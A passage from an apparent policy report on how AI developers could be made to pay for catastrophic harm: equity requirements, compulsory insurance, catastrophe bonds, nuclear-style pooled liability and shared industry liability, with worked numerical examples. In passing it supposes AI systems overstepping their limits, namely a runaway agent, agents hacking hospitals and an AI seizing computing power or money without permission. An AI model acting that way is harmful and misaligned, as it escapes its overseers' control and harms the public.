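Bad loans often reduce a bank's equity over months or years, which gives supervisors time to intervene in stages. An AI developer might have its full $60bn of equity one day and owe $500bn the next, which would take it through every stage of intervention at once.

*Failing Banks* (2025) describes the Federal Reserve's stress test as, in effect, a forward-looking capital requirement for each bank. Mehta proposes something similar for AI, with controls that tighten as soon as a model crosses a preset danger threshold, even if the other scores have not changed.

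A regulator might also double a developer's requirement after a near miss like the Hugging Face intrusion. But raising another $20bn could take months, and the owners would bear little extra risk in the meantime. So the regulator would need to restrict the system straight away, for example by cutting it off from the internet, until the money arrived or an independent review found the fault.

The regulator would still have reason to monitor a developer's equity, because falling sales and fixed computing bills could erode it gradually. If it fell, the regulator could demand new equity or inspect the developer's tests more closely before the owners were tempted to gamble.

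### Entry, relocation and spending on safety

A fixed requirement would burden small developers most. At the 2% annual cost used earlier, a $20bn reserve costs $0.4bn a year. That is about 0.6% of Anthropic's $65bn revenue, but four times the revenue of a start-up that earns $100m. The start-up would probably never raise the $20bn, because investors want to fund research and growth, and few would give it 200 times its annual revenue to put in government bonds.

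If the requirement were 35% of revenue, the start-up would need only $35m. It could afford that, but its owners would have little at stake even if its model were as dangerous as Anthropic's. The companies that find a capital requirement hardest to meet include those whose behaviour it would change most. In Texas, excluding some of these companies improved environmental outcomes. But a capital requirement for AI developers may exclude a start-up that has too little money, even though its models are safer than those of larger rivals.

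Mehta warns that compliance costs could protect large developers from competition, and suggests lighter rules for less capable systems, controlled trials for start-ups and grants for non-profit developers. These measures would help companies with low-risk products, but a small company with a very dangerous model would still have to hold enough money or be restrained in some other way. With fewer competitors, developers might feel less pressure to release models early, but they could charge more and would have more influence over the regulator.

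Developers might also move to countries without a requirement. A government can limit this by applying its rule to any developer that sells AI services to its residents, wherever the developer is based. American states have long required many foreign reinsurers to keep collateral in the United States for similar reasons. But a rule enforced through access to the market gives a government little control over a foreign developer that sells nothing there, even if that developer's AI agents hack the country's hospitals. Mehta suggests minimum international standards, with countries recognising each other's supervision, as they do for banks.

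A capital requirement could leave less money for safety work if a developer has trouble raising equity. Victims cannot collect money that a developer has already spent on testing, so counting safety spending towards the requirement would leave less to compensate them. A separate rule requiring a certain amount of testing would be clearer.

Equity would also not remove every reason developers spend too little on safety. Trout points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that rivals can benefit from the results. Suppose a project costs $1bn and reduces expected harm from the developer's own models by $0.4bn and from its rivals' models by $1.6bn. Even a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would save only $0.4bn, so it would reject the project unless its rivals shared the cost.

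For a rich developer, the trade-off depends mainly on what else the same money could achieve. At 2% a year, holding the $23bn reserve costs $0.46bn, almost as much as the $0.5bn precaution in the opening example. A regulator that knew about that precaution would do better to require it directly. A capital requirement is more useful when the developer knows which precautions work and the regulator does not, provided the requirement leaves the owners with enough at stake to make those precautions worth paying for.

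## Would compulsory insurance work better than required equity?

A regulator that does not know which precautions work could leave that judgment to insurers. If the law required developers to insure against the harm they cause, insurers would have to pay for accidents, and so would have a reason to inspect developers' safety work. Owners would also need less money up front, because they would pay a yearly premium instead of putting up everything they might owe. But a company has less to fear from an accident its insurer will pay for, so compulsory insurance can also make it less careful.

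### Can the insurer check the precaution?

The company in the opening example has $10bn that victims could collect and a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm. Its owners skip a $0.5bn precaution that would cut the chance to 0.2%, because it lowers their expected loss by only $0.08bn. Suppose the law makes the company insure against the full $100bn, and insurers charge a fair premium, equal to the claims they expect to pay.

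| | Cost without the precaution | Cost with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer can check | $1bn premium | $0.2bn premium + $0.5bn precaution = $0.7bn |
| The insurer cannot check | $1bn premium | $1bn premium + $0.5bn precaution = $1.5bn |

If the insurer can check whether the company takes the precaution, taking it lowers the premium by $0.8bn, so the company takes it. If the insurer cannot check, it has to charge the same premium either way. The precaution then saves the company nothing, because the insurer pays for any accident. The insurer therefore expects the company to skip it and charges $1bn.

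These owners would have skipped the precaution even without insurance. Owners with $70bn at stake would have taken it, because it would have saved them $0.56bn. But they would skip it if they had full cover from an insurer that could not check whether they had taken it.

Insurance also affects whether the company goes ahead with an activity. The activity in the example earned its owners $0.3bn, so they would give it up if they had to pay a $1bn premium. That is the right result for society, even though the insurer knows nothing about precautions. But the same premium would also stop an activity that earned $0.8bn, even though it would be worth doing with the precaution, when its full cost would be $0.7bn.

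Shavell found that the best compulsory insurance rule always beats the best minimum-asset requirement when insurers can observe care. People with too little wealth to meet an asset requirement can still take part by paying a premium, and the premium gives them a reason to be careful. When insurers cannot observe care, either rule may be better.

Insurance can reduce a company's incentive to take care, even if an accident would ruin the company anyway. Suppose the law lets the company in the example count its own $10bn toward the requirement and buy about $90bn of cover. The owners would still lose everything in an accident, but the premium of about $0.9bn would leave them only $9.1bn to lose, so the precaution would save them $0.07bn instead of the $0.08bn it would save without insurance.

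Shavell constructed a case in which this small effect makes compulsory insurance the worse rule. Half the people who might take up a dangerous activity have $20,000 in assets and half have $50,000. An accident does $100,000 of harm, and spending $2,490 on care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. Nobody gains more than $13,000 from the activity, so a careless person, who causes $15,000 of harm on average, does more harm than good.

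People with $50,000 save $2,500 on average by taking care, which is just enough to make it worthwhile. People with $20,000 save only $1,000, so they don't take care. A minimum-asset requirement of $50,000 therefore admits only careful people. If the law accepts insurance in place of assets, people with $20,000 can qualify by buying a policy. The regulator can keep them out by raising the required amount above about $87,000, but then people with $50,000 have to buy insurance too. The premium leaves them with less to lose, so they stop taking care.

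Shavell's model treats everyone's wealth as fixed, so an asset requirement can exclude people but cannot make anyone more careful. A company can respond by raising equity, and Shavell accepts that this favours higher asset requirements. If the owners in the example raised another $52.5bn, they would take the precaution without anybody having to check, which is the main advantage of equity over insurance. The extra equity would cost them about $1bn a year at the 2% used earlier, compared with a fair premium of $0.2bn for a company that takes the precaution.

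Insurance would still require capital, because the insurer must be able to pay the $100bn. An insurer with thousands of unrelated policies can hold far less capital than the total it has promised to pay, since few customers will claim in the same year. An insurer that covered only three AI developers would get little of this benefit, so it would need to hold most of the $100bn and would charge the developers for the cost of raising it.

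The two approaches can be combined. *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves* (Seshimo, 2024) proposes compulsory insurance that pays only after victims have taken all of a company's assets. In the example, the owners would lose their $10bn first and the insurer would pay the other $90bn. Companies in Seshimo's model respond by raising enough equity to cover the largest liability they expect. That is easier to imagine for a chemical plant than for a developer whose largest liability could be trillions of dollars, but making owners pay first would be useful at any size because it keeps their money at risk.

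### Precautions that limit the damage

Some precautions make accidents less severe but not less frequent. For example, a developer that can shut down a runaway agent within minutes may have as many accidents as its rivals, but each will do less damage. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) reworked Shavell's model for precautions of this kind.

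Suppose the chance of an accident stays at 1%, and a $0.5bn shutdown system would limit the harm to $20bn instead of $100bn. The system would reduce expected harm by $0.8bn, as much as the original precaution. Owners with $60bn at stake could pay for the $20bn accident in full, but they would skip the system. They expect to lose $0.6bn without it. If they installed it, they would pay $0.5bn and expect to lose another $0.2bn, for a total of $0.7bn. Only owners with at least $70bn at stake would install it.

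In Shavell's model, care falls gradually as wealth falls, so admitting people slightly short of the full amount does little harm. In Kim and Koh's model, anyone below the threshold takes no care, so if carelessness does enough damage, the best rule excludes them all. A regulator who estimated that a careful developer would cause $20bn of harm, and required $20bn of assets, would therefore set the requirement much too low.

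Kim and Koh find that a regulator should set a higher requirement if companies can meet it with insurance. A requirement to hold $70bn in assets excludes every company with less, but if insurance counts, a company with a 1% chance of an accident needs only about $0.7bn to pay the premium. The requirement therefore excludes fewer companies, and they conclude that insurance makes society better off.

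The conclusion depends on an unusual kind of policy. The insurer in the model pays a fixed sum after any accident, so a company that limits the damage keeps the difference. An ordinary liability policy pays only the actual damages, so a fully insured company would gain nothing from the shutdown system unless its insurer lowered the premium after confirming that the system worked.

### Weil's case for insurers as safety inspectors

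The insurer's ability to judge safety is therefore very important. Several American proposals would have private auditors judge safety. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay these auditors, so the most lenient would get the most work. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

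Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a reason to judge risk accurately, because they have to pay claims if they are too lenient and lose customers if they are too strict. An insurer could hire the same experts an auditor would, or hire the auditor. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge whether a model was safe.

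An insurer would base the premium on facts it could observe before any accident, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model, how the model performed in safety evaluations and how widely people used it. It would charge more where the evidence was unclear, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate. Each policy would last a year and cover all of a developer's activities. A large new training run, or a decision to let people download a model, would require a fresh assessment.

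Fire insurers set a good precedent in 1894, when they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they were paying for buildings that faulty wiring had burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy an electrical product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they look for the laboratory's mark. But the victims of an AI system may have no connection with its developer.

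Weil concedes that the risk of a very unlikely catastrophe would barely affect the premium. An insurer may also be judgment-proof, because it can lose no more than its capital. Suppose an insurer with $5bn of capital sells the company in the example $100bn of cover. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the insurer's owners expect to lose only $0.05bn, so they can undercut an insurer that charges the fair premium of $1bn.

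The rules on insurers' own capital may not prevent this. As the earlier table showed, a 1-in-200 standard based on Value-at-Risk requires no capital for a single risk whose probability is below 0.5%.

To deal with this problem, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He would also keep government oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect, and impose punitive damages for near misses. He adds that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, also make catastrophes less likely. The Hugging Face break-in involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, and the same failures could contribute to a much larger disaster.

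The overlap is plausible, but it doesn't ensure that developers will spend enough on precautions. If the insurer covers at most $10bn, the $0.5bn precaution lowers the fair premium for the $100bn accident by only $0.08bn. The developer would take the precaution only if it also prevented at least $0.42bn a year of smaller insured losses. Cheap precautions would easily save enough in premiums to be worth taking, but an expensive one that helped only against catastrophes would not.

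### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout would therefore limit the mandate to catastrophes. He expects a broader requirement, such as $100m of cover for every AI company, to achieve very little. Insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it. They might also charge too little in order to win customers and collect data on losses.

His mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Each would need a minimum of about $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes, and the policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

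A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that covers only its parent. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, already have captives. With a captive, the premiums and losses stay within the same group and no outsider judges the risk. Trout also warns that smaller developers without captives would struggle to find insurance.

Ordinary insurers probably would not supply $2bn of cover. Trout estimates from conversations with them that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of that amount, but that the market would probably fail much above $500m. At the same rate, $2bn of cover would cost $120m–200m a year. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5% of the amount covered.

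Trout proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. Both methods have precedents in nuclear power. Trout prefers a mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and could draw on their technical knowledge.

A mutual could also pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone. In the earlier example, a $1bn project reduced expected harm by $0.4bn at one developer and by $1.6bn at its rivals. A mutual that paid for all of this harm would save $2bn, so its members would approve the project.

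With only $2bn of cover for each developer, though, the mutual would pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. A precaution that cut the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points would lower the fair premium by $16m, a trivial amount for a company worth $1tn, so the mandate would have to work mainly through the safety conditions the insurer attached to its cover. A developer that could not operate without insurance would have to meet those conditions even if they cost far more than the premium.

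The developers who own a mutual might not vote for such conditions. A $0.5bn precaution that saves the mutual $16m is a bad bargain for its members, unless they also fear that a disaster would ruin the industry's reputation. Trout expects outside insurers to charge more and invest less in safety than a mutual, but they would have less reason to object to the precaution because they would not pay for it.

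Trout sees another danger if courts judge developers by their industry's usual practice. An insurer covering the whole industry could then reduce claims by keeping that standard low, and research that raised it would expose the insurer's customers to more lawsuits. He therefore wants strict liability alongside the insurance mandate.

### The record of cyber insurance

Sceptics doubt that insurers would do much inspecting. Trout discusses two of their main works, a 2022 article by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz and a 2025 paper on AI by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that competition can discourage insurers from making their customers safer. If an insurer spends $1m on improving a customer's security, a rival that spent nothing can offer that customer a lower premium.

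Schwarcz and Wolff base much of their argument on cyber insurance, and expect AI insurers to do no better at setting premiums that encourage safety. A liability insurer can reduce claims by preventing harm or by making the harm harder to prove. After some cyber attacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might become evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less able to prevent another attack.

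The same incentive would be dangerous in AI, where the developer often has most of the evidence. An insurer that would have to pay for an intrusion might advise the developer not to investigate it closely.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS, reports that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still had no reliable way to verify their customers' security. The paper nevertheless credits insurers with largely determining which security practices American companies adopted while Congress passed only narrow laws.

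Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have begun to solve the verification problem. They used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now scan customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication. He also argues that crude premiums are better than none. A premium based only on a developer's size would not reward care, but would make rapid expansion more expensive.

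He agrees with the sceptics that the lawyers are a problem, and thinks only a change in the law can solve it. Laws that required companies to disclose breaches gave cyber insurers less reason to conceal them. The dispute is therefore partly about whether legislators will pass such laws for AI before insurers start to cover large risks.

Cyber insurance provides less evidence about disasters, because most policies have low limits or exclude them. In a December 2025 paper, Trout looked at how insurers priced catastrophes from cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear power and terrorism. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they knew they were covering. In the 1970s, for example, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000.

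Insurers have done badly with dangers they had not considered. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5bn, and many then stopped covering terrorism. A law that named the AI catastrophes insurers had to cover would at least make them consider those catastrophes in advance, though the list might not include the one that happens.

Harm that appears slowly is difficult for insurers too. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when the companies responsible had often changed or closed. Some policies cover harm that happened while they were in force, however late the claim, but others cover only claims made before the policy ends. If a mandate allowed policies of the latter kind, a developer could release a model for people to download, let its policy lapse and leave later victims with no insurance to claim against.

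### Insured fuel tanks

Insurers have a better record with underground fuel tanks, which are mostly at filling stations. Federal law requires tank owners to show that they can pay for leaks. Many states set up public funds to pay on the owners' behalf, but Michigan ended its programme and left owners to buy private insurance.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. That amounted to more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, and avoided over $400m in cleanup costs and environmental harm. The average cleanup cost $125,000, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak.

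This strongly supports charging riskier companies more, but it compares private insurance with a public fund, so it does not show that insurance works better than required equity or than leaving owners uninsured. Insurers were also well placed to judge fuel tanks. An old steel tank is easy to recognise, and there are 6,300 new leaks a year nationwide, according to an official estimate cited by the Cato Institute, so an insurer can learn quickly which tanks leak. But no AI catastrophe has happened yet for insurers to learn from, and the developer knows far more about its models than an insurer does.

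Insurance also helped where fines and rules were hard to enforce, but this advantage may matter less for AI. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains that small tank owners can escape fines by going bankrupt, and that firms ignore rules on managing the risk. A government could much more easily inspect a handful of frontier developers than tens of thousands of filling stations.

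### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers are mostly withdrawing from AI. More than 60 property and liability insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Most existing policies were written before companies used AI widely and neither mention nor exclude it. Insurers may therefore owe money for AI losses they never charged for, a problem they call silent cover.

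AI seems to fail three standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Insurers do not know how large the biggest loss could be or how often losses will occur, and they cannot see which models a customer uses or how the customer controls them. Meanwhile, American lawsuits over generative AI rose more than tenfold between 2021 and 2025.

The market for AI-specific insurance is small but growing. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven of its products. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after doing its own evaluation, the kind of inspection Weil has in mind. But the largest of these policies pay only $25m–50m per customer. OpenAI's cover is reportedly limited to about $300m, or 0.3% of the $100bn in the example.

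Many customers depend on the same few models, so one model's failure could cause losses for many of them at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three developers provide the models for more than 80% of deployments. The group, which includes staff of insurers and AI developers, advises insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures of these shared models. That may be prudent for an insurer, but the insurance would then not cover the failures that frontier developers are best placed to prevent.

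Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they shared incident data and agreed on safety standards. For the worst catastrophes, they suggest other sources of money, including a mutual insurer, government support and catastrophe bonds.

### AI catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high return for agreeing to lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers use these bonds to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes that are larger than they want to pay themselves. In January 2026, AI Frontiers published a proposal for AI developers to issue catastrophe bonds too.

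The developer would set up a separate company to sell the bond. That company would hold the investors' money as collateral, in cash or safe securities. Every year the developer would pay investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the specified disaster occurred, some or all of the collateral would help pay for the damage. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond matured.

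The collateral is a segregated reserve funded by outsiders. Because the money is there before the disaster, it removes the danger that the insurer will turn out to be judgment-proof. A regulator could make a minimum amount of such cover a condition of a developer's licence.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. They would want much more than 2% in return, because the estimate is uncertain and they could lose everything. The proposal adds a reward of four to six times the expected loss. Natural-catastrophe bonds have historically paid about two to five times the expected loss.

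| | Multiple of 4 | Multiple of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2% | 2% |
| Added reward | 8% | 12% |
| Yearly coupon | 10% | 14% |
| Cover for $50m a year | $500m | $357m |

The $50m comes from assuming that five developers would each pay about $10m a year. The proposal estimates that this would provide $350m–500m of initial cover, which could grow to $3bn–5bn within years. These figures illustrate what developers might be willing to pay and are unrelated to how much harm the developers could cause. Even $5bn would cover only a twentieth of the harm in the example.

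Like any insurance, the bonds would also weaken developers' reasons to be careful unless safer developers paid less, so the independent safety index mentioned earlier would help to set each developer's coupon. If five developers shared $500m of cover equally, one that cut its coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4m a year. That might pay for an audit, but not for a precaution costing hundreds of millions.

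Investors like natural-catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake in Japan has little effect on the rest of their investments. An AI disaster would probably push down technology shares as well. Suppose a fund owns $100m of technology shares and $10m of AI catastrophe bonds, and a disaster wipes out the bonds and cuts the value of the shares by 30%. The fund loses $40m in total, at a time when it may need cash. If it had owned earthquake bonds instead, an earthquake that wiped them out would probably have lost it only the $10m.

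The proposal suggests investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That bet loses money when the shares rise, so investors would want a higher coupon to pay for it. The correlation would make the bonds more expensive or harder to sell, but it would not harm the victims, because safe collateral should keep its value when technology shares fall.

The trigger, the event that releases the money, would be harder to define. A hurricane bond can use wind speeds, which independent weather stations record and which are closely related to the damage. The proposal covers three kinds of trigger for AI, each with a serious drawback.

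One possible trigger for a catastrophe bond's payout is a court award against the developer. As with a reserve, this could keep victims waiting for years. A large case could also outlast the bond, since most catastrophe bonds run for only a few years, and investors could not get their money back until the case ended.

Another trigger is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of computing power or money without permission. This could release the money within days. But the event might do little damage, or a disaster might happen without it. If the trigger had been any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, OpenAI's minor intrusion in Australia could have cost investors their whole investment. The same trigger might release nothing if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon. Outsiders might also have to rely on the developer to report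 the event, as Australia did with OpenAI.

The third trigger is the total harm from AI across the industry. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but a careless developer's accident could use up money that its careful rivals had paid for. The proposal suggests combining triggers, for example by moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and releasing it once a court confirms liability. That would protect the money during a long case, though victims would still have to wait.

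The proposal argues that investors' refusal to buy the bonds would be a sign that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators think. But investors could equally refuse because they did not understand the trigger or already owned too many technology shares.

For the largest developers, the bonds are also an expensive way to build a small reserve. A $500m bond with a 10% coupon would cost $50m a year. If the owners put $500m of their own money into a reserve instead, it would cost them about $10m a year at the 2% used earlier, plus $10m in expected losses. They would save $30m a year and still bear the loss themselves.

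## Who could pay for losses larger than one company can bear?

Commercial insurers and bond investors might cover a few billion dollars of the harm from an AI disaster, and the developer responsible could pay more from its own funds. If the disaster costs $500bn, other developers or the government would have to pay the rest, or the victims would go unpaid. American nuclear power already has a system that makes the whole industry pay, and most proposals for AI borrow from it.

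### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when few people expected private companies to build nuclear plants without a limit on what they could owe after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts:

| Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|
| The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500m |
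| The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | $15.0bn ($158m per reactor) |
| The same owners, through a 5% surcharge | About $0.8bn |
| Total | $16.3bn |

The owners' liability ends there. Trout and colleagues say the government pays for losses above this limit, but the act only commits Congress to consider further relief and does not specify where the money would come from.

Private cover for nuclear sites is cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1m a year, or 0.2% of the $500m in cover. Insurers told Trout they would want 6–10% for AI catastrophes. The nuclear policy will pay at most $500m over the life of a site, according to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells it.

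Reactor owners pay their $158m shares only after an accident, and no more than $24.7m per reactor in any year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years. The yearly limit protects owners from ruin but delays payments to victims. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

No American nuclear accident has cost more than the private insurance could pay. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71m. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90bn of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn, because three reactors released radiation at Fukushima and each would trigger its own round of payments.

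### Is the cap a subsidy?

Some defenders of the act argue that it does not subsidise nuclear power, because no accident has ever exceeded the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the policy magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed.

Economists disagree widely about the size of the subsidy. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated the cost of full cover from the premiums insurers charged for small amounts of it. They put the subsidy at $22m per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would bring it down to between $2.2m and $5.5m. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications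 of the Analysis* later put the subsidy at about $0.6m, using official estimates of accident risks and a higher cap.

Heyes came to distrust his own figure as much as the one he had corrected. Both studies assumed that insurers knew the true risk of a disaster and priced it correctly, but he thought nobody knew that risk. Estimates of what a cap is worth to reactors can differ by a factor of more than 30, even with decades of operating records, so nobody could say with much confidence what a similar cap would be worth to an AI developer.

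Supporters of the act also argue that it leaves victims better off. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, an article on a pro-nuclear blog, points out that a company in another hazardous industry can pay victims only its insurance plus what the company is worth before it goes bankrupt. Suppose an accident does $50bn of harm, and the plant's owner has $500m of insurance and $3bn that victims could collect. Victims would receive $3.5bn under ordinary law and $16.3bn under the act. But if the owner had $40bn, they would receive $40.5bn under ordinary law and still $16.3bn under the act.

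The payments from other owners help victims, while the cap can hurt them. A law for AI could include the payments without the cap.

### Trout's liability rules for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special rules for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable for these events, up to a cap, and no one else would be liable. They would have to carry insurance for this liability.

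The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would also impose strict liability by treating frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity.

Exclusive liability means victims can sue only the developer. Suppose a hospital uses an agent that a software company built on a developer's model, and an accident could cost $1bn. If victims could sue any of the three, each might want $1bn of cover, and insurers would be promising $3bn for a $1bn accident. With exclusive liability, one $1bn policy is enough. The hospital would then have less reason to supervise the agent, but such rules usually let the company that pays victims recover money from others at fault.

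Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. He would set it well above what developers could afford, and doubts that a cap much higher than $200bn would make them more careful. That figure is now out of date, because Anthropic's cash and the proceeds of its share sales came to about $237bn. A $200bn cap would therefore protect money that victims could otherwise collect.

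A liability cap can also discourage worthwhile precautions. Suppose a $3bn precaution would reduce the probability of a disaster that does $1tn of harm by 0.8 percentage points. It would prevent $8bn of harm on average, but with liability capped at $200bn, it would reduce the developer's expected legal bill by only $1.6bn. The developer would then take the precaution only if it also stood to lose enough customers or future profits in the disaster.

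### Friedman's shared residual liability

Friedman would have the rest of the industry pay what the responsible developer cannot. His model is the state insurance guaranty association. When an insurer becomes insolvent, the association pays many of its policyholders' claims, up to a limit, and charges the other insurers in the state for the cost.

Under Friedman's proposal, the other frontier developers would pay in proportion to how risky they were. A formula might estimate each developer's risk from how much computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

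Suppose there are five developers, and A causes a disaster that does $250bn of harm. A pays $50bn, which is everything it has, so the other four owe $200bn. C and E cannot pay their full shares, and the law passes the missing $25bn on to B and D in proportion to their risk scores:

| Developer | Risk score | Initial share | Most it can pay | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | $80bn | $300bn | $96.7bn |
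| C | 3 | $60bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| D | 2 | $40bn | $100bn | $48.3bn |
| E | 1 | $20bn | $5bn | $5bn |

The victims receive the full $250bn, but C and E have lost everything because of A's mistake.

A developer could reduce its share by lowering its score. If C's score fell from 3 to 2, its initial share would fall from $60bn to about $44bn. But under a formula based on computing, model size and revenue, C could lower its score only by doing less business or building smaller models, not by testing its models more carefully.

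### Would developers monitor one another?

Suppose the probability of A's disaster is 1%, and the $0.5bn precaution from the opening example would cut it to 0.2%. A's owners have $50bn to lose, so the precaution saves them only $0.4bn on average and they skip it. Shared liability doesn't change their calculation, because they lose everything in a disaster either way.

It does give the other four a reason to intervene. The precaution would save them $1.6bn on average, nearly half of it for B. They could offer A $0.1bn towards the cost, or B could pay the entire $0.5bn itself and still save more than it spent. Friedman also expects developers to share safety tools and to agree on common practices and outside audits.

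However, B can act only if it knows that A has skipped the precaution, and A may not want to show an unreleased model to a competitor. Each developer would also prefer the others to pay.

Nuclear power offers a test of Friedman's idea. In 1975 Congress made reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, but Trout notes that they formed neither a mutual insurer nor an effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. This is a weak test because each owner could then owe only about $5m per reactor for an accident, compared with almost $100bn for B.

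Three Mile Island convinced nuclear plant owners that one company's accident could ruin the whole industry. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their owners. When one utility didn't heed its warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the removal of the utility's two top executives. Trout considers the institute an unusually effective example of self-regulation. Since the owners owed no shared payments after Three Mile Island, they were probably responding mainly to the threat to their reputation and the prospect of tougher regulation.

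The same shared interest can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. AI developers who were liable for one another's disasters might similarly help hide the evidence a victim would need to win in court.

Monitoring could also help where developers are careful but mistaken. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous kind of system to be safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 23%. If they shared their test results, they might catch the mistake.

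### Would developers take less care?

Shared liability could make a developer careless if its rivals began to pay before it had lost everything. If A paid only the first $20bn and the others paid the rest, the precaution would save A $0.16bn on average instead of $0.4bn. Friedman therefore thinks the simplest solution is to make the responsible developer use up all its assets before its rivals pay anything, just as a guaranty association pays only after an insurer becomes insolvent.

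He is reluctant to insist on this, because A might be close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology. Another option is to let A survive and treat the other developers' payments as loans that it must repay. That would preserve A's incentives only if A stayed profitable enough to repay the loans. It would also give developers a new argument for leniency, since any of them could claim that their research is too important to interrupt.

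### Can competitors lawfully cooperate on safety?

Competitors that agree on how to develop their products may break antitrust law. American courts generally forbid agreements to fix prices or limit output, but judge many others by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test.

That is more plausible for a common audit than for a promise to delay new models by six months, which would restrict what customers can buy. Friedman would remove the doubt by writing an antitrust exemption into the law. The exemption would need limits, since B could demand audits that A couldn't afford and present this as a safety measure. Requiring a government observer at the developers' meetings, or regulatory approval for any common standard, would make that harder.

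### Would one disaster weaken every payer?

The same disaster could also leave the other developers unable to cover the losses. Customers might stop using AI, investors might sell their shares, and governments might ban the kind of system that failed. If the disaster reduced what each of the other four could pay by 70%, they could contribute only $136.5bn of the $200bn. The victims would be $63.5bn short, and all four developers would be bankrupt.

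The insurance industry is better suited to this arrangement because one insurer's failure usually leaves most of its competitors healthy, although a financial crisis can damage them all. Reactor owners are in between. They can usually keep selling electricity after someone else's accident, but Japan closed nearly all its reactors for several years after Fukushima.

A law could spread the payments out, as Price-Anderson does. Over ten years, the four developers would owe $20bn a year, including almost $10bn from B. This would prevent some bankruptcies, but victims would have to rely on the future profits of an industry that had just suffered a disaster.

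Developers could instead pay into a mutual insurer every year and have it invest the money in government bonds, which would probably keep their value. Trout observes that nuclear operators began to police themselves effectively only once they were paying premiums in advance.

### Trout's government indemnity fees

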